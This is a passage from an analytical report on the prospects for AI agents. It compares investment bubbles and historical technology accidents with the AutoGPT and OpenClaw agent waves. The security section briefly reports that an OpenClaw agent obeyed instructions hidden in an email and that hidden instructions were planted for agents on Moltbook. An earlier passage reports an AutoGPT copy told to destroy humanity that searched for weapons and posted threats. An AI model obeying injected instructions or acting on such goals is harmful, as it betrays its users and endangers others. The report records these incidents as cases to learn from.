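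According to Wang and Chen, an AI investment pays off only if each year's revenue from AI covers the cost of equipment divided by its useful life, plus running costs and a reasonable return on capital. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a data centre that lasts five years, pays $10 billion a year to run it and needs a 10% return. It must bring in $20 billion for the equipment, $10 billion for running costs and $10 billion for the return, or $40 billion a year. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, it must bring in about $53 billion a year. With revenue of $45 billion, investors would get their 10% return in the first case but not in the second, even if customers found the company's agents equally useful in both.

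Circular financing makes real demand harder to judge. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a model developer that then spends the money on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Wang and Chen suggest that a bubble is more likely when companies justify their spending by demand from customers that depend on continued AI investment. Anglo-American Brush had a similar weakness because much of its income came from licensees that were spending their own shareholders' money.

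### How a crash could slow agents

Agents could become more expensive after a crash. Suppose a company charges 60 cents for a job that costs it $1 in computing, and its investors cover the loss to win customers. When the investors stop paying, the company has to charge at least $1. A customer who values the job at 80 cents then stops using the agent, even though it works as well as before.

A crash could also make computing cheaper, at least for a while, if bankrupt owners sold their data centres at a loss. Wang and Chen compare data centres to the excess fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid around 2000, which eventually proved useful. But cables can sit unused for years and still be useful, whereas AI chips may be out of date by the time demand returns. Buildings and power connections should keep more of their value. Cheap second-hand equipment also hurts manufacturers, as it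 did in London, so a few years of low prices might be followed by a shortage of new chips.

Some suppliers would probably fail. A business that had built its invoicing around a failed supplier's agent would have to find a replacement, connect it to its own systems and test it. Companies that sell only agents would be in the most danger. Large cloud companies have other sources of profit and could keep their agents running through a long slump if they still thought the agents were worth the cost.

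Customers might also become more cautious, as Hammond's did after 1882. They could insist on a long trial or refuse to pay until an agent had proved reliable. This would slow adoption, but it would do the least harm to agents that worked.

These effects matter more for a forecast with a near deadline. In Britain, about six years passed between the crash of 1882 and the start of large-scale electricity supply, partly because of the Electric Lighting Act. If a crash in 2027 delayed agents as long, they could easily miss a 2031 target and still be in wide use by 2040.

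## Past episodes in which enthusiasm ran ahead of safety or usefulness

A technology can get into trouble by injuring people or failing to do what its makers promised, as well as through a crash in share prices. Steamboats, radium tonics, expert systems, gene therapy and self-driving cars all attracted enthusiasm before anyone had shown that they were both safe and useful. Their later histories differ widely. Americans largely gave up radium drinks in the 1930s, but a century earlier they had travelled more and more by steamboat while boilers kept exploding.

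### Steamboats

Steamboats offered fast travel both up and down the Mississippi and its tributaries. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that passengers on these western rivers travelled about 31 million miles in 1825 and 385 million in 1838. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people across the United States between 1816 and 1848.

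Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the boat's main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept the fires burning to be ready to leave. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months, knew that low water was dangerous but did not know why.

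An explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed about 60 people in 1830. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate boiler explosions, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team ran experiments that included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded, and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers learned of this because the Institute printed only 500 copies of its report, although it also published the findings in its journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the Institute's.

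Three steamboat disasters between April and June 1838 finally led Congress to act. One was the explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati, which killed 136 people according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, or 151 according to Langlois and colleagues. That July, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required an inspection of every boiler twice a year but set no test for a boiler to pass. The inspector only had to say whether he thought the boilers "sound and fit for use", and the owner seeking the certificate paid him $5. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the Act on explosions or deaths.

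In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stronger steamboat law. Every year, inspectors had to test each high-pressure boiler with water at one and a half times the highest steam pressure they would allow. They also had to check that the boiler would get enough water whether or not the boat was moving, and they could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach.

Multiplying the yearly accident rates by the traffic figures in Langlois and colleagues' paper gives about 103 explosions and 1,190 deaths on the western rivers from 1845 to 1852. From 1853 to 1860 there were about 47 explosions and 580 deaths, even though traffic was nearly three-quarters higher, so the death rate per mile fell by more than two-thirds.

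Steamboat travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, so the law does not deserve all the credit. Shortly before 1852, for example, many owners had fitted a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers while the boat was stopped. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and estimated that, without the law, the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but only about 1.7 times in 1860. The projection is rough, but it suggests that the law made travel safer several years sooner.

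Passengers kept travelling by steamboat, covering 1.4 billion miles on the western rivers in 1852 and 1.9 billion in 1860. This may be partly because the alternatives were no safer. Langlois and colleagues think stagecoaches were considerably more dangerous.

The 1852 law still had large gaps. It covered only boats that carried passengers, and it let nine supervising inspectors run their districts largely as they liked. In April 1865 the Sultana, which could legally carry 376 people, exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 on board. Perhaps 1,800 died, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. Voulgaris reports that the man who had just repaired the boiler said the captain was in too much of a hurry to let him do the job properly. Congress set up a national inspection service with wider powers in 1871, 64 years after Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful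 American steamboat.

### Radium tonics and radium dials

In the 1910s and 1920s, doctors gave patients radium for arthritis, high blood pressure and many other complaints. Rowland (1994), a history of American research on people with radium in their bodies, reproduces a 1915 advertisement for radium preparations that mentions their acceptance by the American Medical Association.

The best-known product was Radithor, bottled water containing radium, which William Bailey began selling in 1925. Bailey falsely claimed to have a doctorate and guaranteed that Radithor was "harmless in every respect", according to the ORAU radiation museum's page *Radithor (ca. 1928)*. Customers bought more than 400,000 bottles at $1 each.

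Evidence of the danger appeared in 1925, the year Radithor went on sale. That October, Harrison Martland, a New Jersey medical examiner, told other doctors about illness among women who painted watch dials with luminous radium paint. The women had swallowed the paint while shaping their brushes with their lips. Their factory was in Orange, the town next to Bailey's.

Eben Byers, a wealthy steel executive, began drinking Radithor, a radium tonic, in December 1927 for an injured arm. He felt better, drank about three bottles a day for two years and sent cases of it to his friends. In 1930 his teeth began to fall out. Surgeons later removed most of his jaw, and he died in 1932.

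The Federal Trade Commission ordered Bailey in December 1931 to stop saying that Radithor was harmless or had medical benefits. His laboratory had apparently closed by early 1931, so the order can't have stopped production. Bailey blamed the Depression. Publicity about the dial painters may also have hurt sales, but nobody has separated these causes.

Customers' satisfaction was a poor guide to the safety of radium products. Rowland reports that most people who took in radium suffered no recognisable harm, but those who took in a lot had a high risk of cancer, which sometimes appeared decades later. According to *Radium Drinks*, TIME's report on Byers's death, the man who had prescribed Radithor to him said that he drank as much radium water himself and was "active and healthy". New York's mayor, James Walker, used a device that added a short-lived radioactive gas to his drinking water, and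 he told reporters he would not stop.

Radithor helped change the law. The FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* describes an exhibition of legal but dangerous or worthless products, including Radithor, that the agency put together to show what was wrong with the 1906 law. Congress acted only after a poisonous solvent in another medicine had killed more than 100 people. The 1938 Act required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*.

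Luminous dials also contained radium, but their history was different. People found them useful for telling the time in the dark, and by 1920 American companies had made more than a million radium watches and clocks. The owner of the Orange factory hired Harvard researchers, who suspected that radium was harming the dial painters, and then asked them to delay publishing their findings. But around 1925 employers stopped painters from putting brushes in their mouths. By 1994 Rowland knew of no radium-induced cancer in anyone who had entered the trade after 1925.

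The industry shrank and then grew again in the Second World War, when pilots needed instruments they could read without cockpit lights. In 1941 a government committee set the first official limit on radium in a worker's body, based on measurements of 27 people. Manufacturers had stopped using radium on watch and clock dials by the 1970s, according to the EPA's *Radioactivity in Antiques*.

Employers could stop dial painters from pointing their brushes with their lips, the deadliest part of the work, and still sell glowing watches. Radithor, a drink containing radium, could not be made safe in a similar way because customers bought it for the radium.

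### Expert systems

Expert systems were computer programs that imitated a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of "if this, then that" rules. Programmers interviewed the specialist and wrote the rules by hand. In the early 1980s, promoters promised that companies could copy their scarcest experts.

Some systems did useful work. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, began using a program called XCON in 1980 to check that each customer's order included all the right parts. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. But the company kept changing its products, so its staff had to revise a large share of XCON's rules every year, and changing one rule could disrupt the others.

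The programs were also brittle. They could do well on cases their developers had anticipated and then give a wrong answer to a slightly different one, with no indication of uncertainty. Even programs that did well in tests were not always used. MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antibiotics, performed about as well as specialists in tests in the 1970s, but doctors never adopted it for routine care.

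Sales of the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, once cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same job. In a survey published in 1995, the information-systems researcher Grandon Gill found that companies were still using and maintaining only about a third of the early commercial expert systems. He mostly blamed organisational problems, such as developers leaving, rather than technical failures. Ordinary software still uses hand-written rules for tasks such as checking prescriptions and loan applications, although few people now call these programs expert systems.

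Expert systems had no equivalent of the explosion of the steamboat Moselle or the death of Eben Byers from drinking radium water. They usually gave advice to a person, who could ignore it, so there was little public pressure for safety laws. Most disappeared because keeping them up to date was more trouble than it was worth.

### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving the patient's cells a working copy of a faulty gene, often inside a modified virus. When trials began around 1990, researchers expected gene therapy to become a treatment for single-gene diseases in less than a decade, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*. An early trial on a four-year-old girl caused great excitement, although *Progresses towards safe and efficient gene therapy vectors* notes that she still needed the usual medicine for her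 condition.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial in 1999. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust* recounts that he had a mild form of a liver disorder and was living a normal life on medication. The virus carrying the new gene set off a severe immune reaction, and he died four days after treatment. Researchers had considered such viruses reasonably safe, but *CRISPR Gene Therapy* reports that two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier experiments.

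US regulators stopped gene therapy trials at the University of Pennsylvania, which had treated Gelsinger. A second setback affected much more of the field. Doctors in France had successfully treated children born almost without an immune system, but two of the children then developed an illness like leukaemia. In January 2003 the FDA halted every American trial that used the same kind of virus in blood stem cells. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* says that the agency eased the ban that April.

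The slump lasted much longer than the three-month formal halt. Five of 20 patients with the same immune disorder developed leukaemia within two to six years of treatment, according to *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases*. A sixth case appeared after about 15 years. European regulators did not approve a gene therapy until 2012, more than two decades after the first trials. Even then, almost nobody bought the treatment, and its maker withdrew it in 2017.

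Gene therapy researchers learned from the field's failures and improved their methods. *Gene therapy*, a review of its clinical use, describes treatments for inherited diseases as rapidly entering medical practice, though a forecaster in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that the field had failed.

### Self-driving cars

Two prominent forecasts about self-driving cars were far too optimistic. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that they would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

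On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but that its software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off when Uber's own software was driving. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. Uber suspended testing for months and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

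By 2023, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was carrying passengers in San Francisco in driverless cars. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its vehicles' safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

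Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and continued to expand. By September 2026 the public could use its driverless cars in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month it provided 1,528,823 rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator figures reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Passengers are clearly using the service for real journeys, but it is less clear whether it makes economic sense, since Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

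### Whether accidents end technologies

The table sorts the cases by how useful they were in their early years and how much harm they did. Radium dials and XCON have their own entries because their histories differed from those of radium tonics and most other expert systems.

| | Little physical harm early on | Serious harm early on |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly useful early on | XCON (in use for years) | Steamboats (traffic grew); radium dials (lasted for decades) |
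| Little proven use early on | Most other expert systems (faded) | Radium tonics (abandoned); gene therapy (slumped, then recovered); self-driving cars (some companies quit, Waymo grew) |

Accidents alone did not decide which technologies survived. Of the five entries that did serious harm, people abandoned only radium tonics soon afterwards. Most expert systems disappeared without hurting anyone. But accidents can delay a technology by years. Thirteen years passed between Gelsinger's death and the first European approval of a gene therapy, and the deaths and leukaemias were a major reason for the delay.

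Steamboats and radium dials fit the idea that dangerous technologies survive because they are useful. Gene therapy and self-driving cars fit it less well, because neither had proved very useful when its worst accidents happened. They survived because enough funders expected them to become useful. People kept riding steamboats because they were useful, but that did not by itself make the boats safer, and engineers and Congress took decades to deal with boiler explosions.

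Usefulness is also easier to judge in hindsight. In 1925 many doctors would have put radium tonics in the top row of the table, and they could have cited grateful patients as support. Anyone who puts AI agents in the top row today because their users are enthusiastic could be making the same mistake. Controlled tests of agents' work are better evidence than users' enthusiasm.

Whether someone can remove the danger without removing the benefit may matter more. Boat owners could add a pump, dial painters could keep brushes out of their mouths, and gene therapy researchers could design safer viruses. Bailey could not take the radium out of Radithor, because he was selling it as a radium tonic. This explanation was drawn from these cases, so they can't also be used to test it.

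### One company or a whole field

The Cruise accident ended that company's robotaxi service while its competitor Waymo grew, but the leukaemia cases in France stopped gene therapy trials across the United States. A likely reason for the difference is that the American trials used the same kind of virus as the French one, so regulators had grounds to suspect all of them. Cruise and Waymo had developed their software separately, and California could suspend Cruise's permits without affecting Waymo's.

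Steamboat disasters fell between these extremes. An explosion destroyed one boat and perhaps its owner's business, but other boats used similar boilers, and Congress eventually regulated them all. Agents from different companies often run on the same few language models, so a flaw in one model could affect many products at once, while a mistake in how one company set up its agent might damage only that company.

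### How much five cases can tell a forecaster

We can't tell from five well-known cases how often accidents end technologies, just as we can't tell from famous bubbles what causes bubbles. The five cases probably leave out technologies that accidents killed early, and also technologies whose minor accidents were fixed and attracted little notice. Nobody knows which group is larger, so we can't tell whether the five cases make accidents look more or less likely to end a technology than they are.

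Whether a technology counts as a success also depends on the date of assessment, as it does for the technologies on Gartner's charts. Radium dials were thriving in 1943 but had disappeared by the 1970s. For a forecast about agents in 2031, a technology that takes 13 years to recover, as gene therapy did, counts as a failure.

The cases are useful mainly for showing what can happen. A technology can survive a terrible accident, and a useful one can remain unsafe for a long time. The cases also suggest which features of agents to examine.

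| Case | What agents have in common with it | How agents differ |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | People hand over control and may not see a fault developing | Developers can change an agent within hours, whereas a boiler stayed in service for years |
| Radium tonics | Users may be satisfied while harm builds up unseen | Users can check much of an agent's work, and can often repair the damage |
| Expert systems | Software may fail on cases that its makers did not expect | Agents take actions as well as giving advice, and do not depend on thousands of hand-written rules |
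| Gene therapy | Some actions are impossible to undo | Gene therapy trials treated small numbers of patients under medical supervision |
| Self-driving cars | The system acts by itself, and a human supervisor may stop paying attention | A robotaxi does one job in places where it has permission to operate |

Self-driving cars are the closest match to AI agents because they also act for their users in a changing environment. But they needed permits to carry passengers in California, while anyone can install OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, without one. Agents can therefore spread faster than robotaxis did and are harder for a regulator to suspend after an accident.

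Whether an agent's actions can be undone depends on what its user lets it do. If a coding agent deletes a file, the programmer can restore it from a backup, but if an agent sends a customer's medical records to the wrong address, nobody can undo the disclosure. A single product may do both kinds of work, so one judgement about whether agents' actions are reversible would be misleading.

Fast revision helps only after someone has found the problem. A developer who learns that an agent is vulnerable to forged invoices can send every customer a correction the same day, which no boiler maker could have done. But a faulty update can reach every customer just as quickly. And if an agent has been adding security holes to its users' software unnoticed for a year, correcting the agent does not repair the code it has already written.

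How easily developers can remove the danger and keep the benefit depends on the use. Suppose an agent pays a building firm's bills and occasionally pays a forged one. Its maker could require the book-keeper to approve any payment to a new supplier. If only one bill in 20 comes from a new supplier, the firm would keep most of the time savings. An agent that answers emergency orders from new customers overnight would be harder to fix in this way, because nobody is awake to approve them.

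## Two waves of enthusiasm for do-it-yourself agents: AutoGPT in 2023 and OpenClaw in 2026

AutoGPT and OpenClaw are free programs that let people run an AI agent on their own computers. Both became famous within weeks on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and commentators later dismissed both. The commentators were largely right about AutoGPT, which was too unreliable for most work. OpenClaw's downloads fell by more than half in the spring of 2026 but recovered by June, and people were still using it in November.

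### How AutoGPT worked

Toran Bruce Richards, a video-game developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the model it ran on. A user gave the agent a role and up to five goals, such as researching waterproof headphones and writing a report on the best ones. AutoGPT sent these to GPT-4 with a list of permitted commands, such as searching the web or saving a file. GPT-4 returned a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command. AutoGPT ran the command, added the result to its records and sent them to GPT-4, which returned another command. The cycle repeated until GPT-4 marked the task complete or the user stopped it.

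Claude Code uses much the same loop to fix failing tests. In 2023 the loop was new to most people, who were excited that a program could apparently set its own subtasks. By the end of April, more than 100,000 GitHub users had "starred" AutoGPT to bookmark or endorse it. One person told a copy of AutoGPT to destroy humanity, and it searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter.

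### Why AutoGPT went in circles

The standard version of GPT-4 could handle only about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, or roughly 6,000 English words. A few web pages could fill that space and push out the results of earlier steps. AutoGPT stored old results and tried to retrieve the relevant ones, but when this failed, the agent might search for the same headphones again.

Errors also built up. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps and an 8% chance of completing 50. A coding agent can often recover, because a failing test shows that something is wrong. AutoGPT had no such test for a report on headphones, so GPT-4 had to evaluate its own output and could stop too early or keep adding subtasks.

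Repeating steps without making progress was expensive. OpenAI charged 3 cents for every 1,000 tokens that GPT-4 read and 6 cents for every 1,000 it wrote. A step that read 6,000 tokens and wrote 500 therefore cost 21 cents, and a job of 50 such steps cost $10.50 whether or not it succeeded.

Late in 2023, Grégoire Mialon and colleagues tested AutoGPT on GAIA, a set of questions that people can answer with ordinary tools such as a web browser. Using GPT-4, AutoGPT correctly answered about 14% of the easiest questions, fewer than 1% of the intermediate ones and none of the hardest. People correctly answered 92% overall. On the intermediate questions, GPT-4 did slightly better alone, without any tools, than it did through AutoGPT.

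Investors still put $12 million into AutoGPT that October. Its developers later turned it into a different product that lets users build agents by connecting ready-made blocks. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall*, a post on a personal technology blog, lists AutoGPT among early agents that drew massive attention and then faded. This description is probably right, although the post gives no usage figures for AutoGPT.

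### What OpenClaw added

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built the first version of OpenClaw in about an hour in November 2025. According to The AI Corner, a newsletter that summarised one of his talks, he had gone to the kitchen for food and wanted to use his phone to check on the agents running on his computer.

OpenClaw lets people give an agent instructions through messaging apps they already use, such as WhatsApp or Discord. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, describes an agent that manages files, checks email, changes calendars, shops online and remembers things between conversations. *Agents Unleashed*, a newsletter article about the design, explains that OpenClaw keeps text files about the user, the agent and the agent's rules, which both the user and the agent can edit. Another file sets when the agent wakes up and checks its connected apps, so it can act without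 a new message.

A user on a train could text the agent "move my dentist appointment to a morning next week." The agent could look up the dentist's address in old emails, remember that the user works late on Tuesdays, and send the request. It can do this only because it has access to the user's email, calendar and computer.

The basic loop had changed little since AutoGPT, but developers had found ways to reduce some of its problems. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, OpenClaw and its rival Hermes Agent both use the model to summarise old messages when the conversation becomes too long. Hermes Agent can also use a separate model to check whether it has met a goal, and OpenClaw can do something similar with an add-on. The models were also much better than GPT-4.

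### From a weekend project to a Super Bowl advert

OpenClaw was originally called Clawdbot, and few people outside technical circles noticed it until January 2026. Late that month Anthropic objected that the name sounded too much like Claude. Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot and, three days later, OpenClaw. During the name changes, scammers launched a cryptocurrency called $CLAWD, which reached a market value of $16 million before Steinberger disowned it and the price collapsed.

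By 3 February OpenClaw had more than 140,000 stars. That month a Super Bowl advert promoted AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address and described the service as an easy, secure version of OpenClaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that visitors could only reserve a username there, and thought it looked like "vaporware". On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He told Fortune (2026) that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project's server.

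In March, the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, said that "every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy (Axios, *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*). *The Lobster in the Machine*, an article for the United Nations University, ranked OpenClaw with Linux, the iPhone and ChatGPT. GitHub later called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history (Cochran, 2026, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*). This enthusiasm fits the definition of a mania, since nobody had yet shown how well OpenClaw worked or how safe it was.

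### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January. It soon claimed 1.5 million agents on its home page. Some appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, and screenshots of their posts spread quickly.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people had registered the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, said his own agent had registered 500,000 accounts, because the site did not limit registrations. Wiz also found that people could post while pretending to be agents. *MoltNet* (2026), a later study of behaviour on the forum, followed 148,000 agents over a month, about a tenth of the number claimed.

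*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. An agent left alone tends to post on a regular schedule, and a person who steps in disrupts that schedule. The posts behind the story of emerging AI consciousness came from accounts with clear signs of human involvement. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had also bypassed Moltbook's checks to post spam in bulk and to plant hidden instructions for other agents.

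Even the genuine agents were less independent than they looked. *When Agents Talk* points out that an agent's owner writes the files that determine its opinions and favourite subjects. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that information rarely spread beyond the site and that votes carried little information. Moltbook shows that thousands of people were curious enough to connect an agent to it, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how many had found a use for one.

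### Security

A security breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January. Some early OpenClaw users set it up in a way that left their systems open to the public. The researcher Matvey Kukuy hid instructions in an email to an OpenClaw agent, and the agent followed them at once. In March, *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026) described a fake OpenClaw installer that stole passwords and gave an attacker control of the victim's computer.

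Estimates of how many OpenClaw "skills" (add-ons that teach it new tasks) are malicious differ widely. Steinberger complained that the press had called 20% of them malicious, when a scan of all 67,000 had found about 0.3%. The lower estimate comes from the project itself and still amounts to about 200 malicious skills. Both percentages could also mislead because they ignore how often each skill is installed, and one popular malicious skill could do more harm than a hundred unused ones.

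Steinberger's team restricted what the agent could reach, but this broke some of the tasks people relied on. As with Radithor, part of the danger came from what customers wanted, in this case an agent with access to everything. But tighter limits may still preserve much of the benefit. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, asks permission before editing files and by default runs in an isolated part of the computer. Gael Breton, a co-founder of the marketing company Authority Hacker, said on X that Cowork could do 90% of what OpenClaw did, much more securely, though this was his impression rather than a test result.

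### Whether OpenClaw collapsed

*OpenClaw Rise and Fall* attributes what it calls OpenClaw's collapse to a change in pricing. Many users had connected OpenClaw to Claude through a flat subscription costing up to $200 a month. The same amount of computing would have cost more than five times as much at Anthropic's normal rates. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover outside tools. By the blog's estimate, a task that had cost a subscriber nothing extra now cost between 50 cents and $2. Google searches for OpenClaw had peaked in mid-March and fell sharply in April.

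Searches are a poor measure of use because people who already have OpenClaw have little reason to look it up. But downloads did fall. The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) reported 1.9 million a week in early March. Later that month, The Information's *Claude is Gaining on OpenClaw* reported more than 400,000 in one day, compared with a record of 500,000. Steinberger said that weekly downloads fell to about 835,000 in May and then rose to a record 4.7 million in June. *openclaw* (2026), from the software directory DepScope, showed 3.06 million weekly downloads in mid-June, which supports his account of a recovery.

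Development continued too. The project released version 2.0 on 30 August, with 933 contributors according to Rudolph's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026), and *v2026.10.1* (OpenClaw, 2026) in October. By then a non-profit foundation was running the project, with OpenAI as a major donor.

The best figures on OpenClaw's later use come from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models and publishes the traffic of apps that agree to tracking. On 26 May it showed OpenClaw using 154 billion tokens a day, according to Captain Jack Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* By late November the figure was 488 billion, about three times as many. That was only about 1.6% of OpenRouter's traffic, based on the weekly total of 210 trillion tokens in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

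These figures show that use did not collapse, at least among OpenRouter users, but the number of users may not have tripled, because the same people could be giving their agents longer jobs. The figures also leave out anyone who connects OpenClaw directly to a model company. That group may be large, because OpenAI confirmed on the day of Anthropic's change that its subscribers could use their plans with OpenClaw. Since those subscribers could still get cheap computing, the episode is a weak test of what happens when cheap computing ends.

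### What stars, downloads and agent counts measure

Starring a project on GitHub takes one click and does not require installing it. People rarely remove their stars, so the total keeps rising after they lose interest. OpenClaw's count rose from 247,000 on 2 March to 359,370 on 17 April, although Google searches had fallen sharply by then.

GitHub stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts involved in suspected campaigns to inflate star counts. The study found that fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. Nothing here suggests that AutoGPT or OpenClaw bought stars, but their star counts would be poor measures of use even if every star were genuine.

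Downloads are better evidence, but they count installations, not people, and one automated system can download a program thousands of times. Amplifying's *npm downloads* shows that in early May 2026, daily installations of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week and then fell back.

Updates inflate the count as well. OpenClaw had 106 releases in its first 230 days, or about three a week. Someone who installed every release would download it about three times a week, so 4.7 million downloads could come from about 1.5 million installations. The AI Corner nevertheless reported that 4.7 million people had downloaded it. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* estimates that only 135,000 copies were running in early April, though it gives no source. Around the same time, Snyk's *openclaw* page showed 353,842 stars and an average of 1.6 million weekly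 downloads.

Moltbook's registrations were the least useful of these measures because one person could create thousands of agents for almost nothing. A star indicates little more than that someone has heard of a technology, and a download indicates at most that someone tried it. To measure adoption of OpenClaw, we would need to know how many of the people who installed it in January were still giving it tasks in June.

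### The two waves compared

| | AutoGPT in 2023 | OpenClaw in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | GPT-4 often lost track of long tasks | Newer models could complete many long tasks, but still failed unpredictably |
| Cost of a 50-step job | About $10.50 | About $1.30 at Claude Sonnet 4.6's normal rates; nothing extra on a subscription before April |
| Security | The agent could browse and edit files, but usually had no access to the user's messages | The agent often had access to email, files and accounts, and attackers targeted its users |
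| Large companies | OpenAI released its first web-browsing agent for consumers in January 2025 | Several companies launched similar products by March |

The costs are based on the same number of tokens, although an OpenClaw agent often processes more because it carries so much stored information. Even so, a much better model had become several times cheaper to run.

Large companies reacted much faster in 2026, partly because they already had working agents. Anthropic released Cowork in January, and Axios reports that its publicity brought more users to OpenClaw. In March, Anthropic added a way to start Cowork tasks from a phone, Nvidia released tools to make OpenClaw more secure, and Perplexity and Snowflake announced agents for businesses. These products could take users from OpenClaw while making agents more common overall. Volunteers were still managing OpenClaw when The Information's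 *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* described their dilemma over whether to keep it experimental or make it dependable enough for companies.

### A repeated fad or early evidence of demand

A sceptic could treat the two waves as the same fad. In both, a demonstration impressed people, the project gained many GitHub stars, and the agent then proved less reliable than it had looked. In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed "intelligent agents" as a technology that swings repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. On this view, OpenClaw's popularity is weak evidence of whether people will use agents in 2031.

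Alternatively, AutoGPT may have been a bad product that revealed a real wish to hand over whole tasks. On this account, people gave up on it because GPT-4 could not do the work at a reasonable price, and came back to agents when better models could. The recovery in OpenClaw's downloads after Anthropic raised the cost supports this, as does the growth of other agents. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that the share of traffic from accounts labelled as agents rose from 8% to 76% in a year. Agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the share of people using them must have grown less.

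The second reading fits the evidence better. A pure fad should not have recovered within two months of a price rise, or still been growing on OpenRouter in November. But people may want an assistant that can do everything without wanting the agents available, and download and token counts don't show how many people gave up after a week.

AutoGPT had failed by late 2023, but that did not mean agents in general had failed. Similarly, personal agents could become common even if most people stop using OpenClaw, the one that made them famous. In late November 2026, its newer rival Hermes Agent used more than three times as many tokens on OpenRouter.

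## What surveys of firms report

Download counts are a poor measure of adoption by businesses, which often buy agents as part of larger software packages. Surveys go to businesses directly, but the share of organisations they report as having agents ranges from 17% to 79%. The lowest figure comes from Gartner's 2026 survey of technology executives. The highest comes from Genpact's *79% of Enterprises Report AI Agents in Production* (2026), a press release from a company that sells agent-based services.

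Two surveys by consulting firms fall in between. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) gives 53% for large US organisations. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), gives 40% for large organisations and 22% for smaller ones.

People often quote two more surveys alongside these, although neither measures agents separately. One is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. A healthcare consultant tabulates its results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the other survey, which covers four countries.

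| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US businesses of all sizes with employees | **Any AI** used in the past two weeks | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | **Any AI** in current use | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
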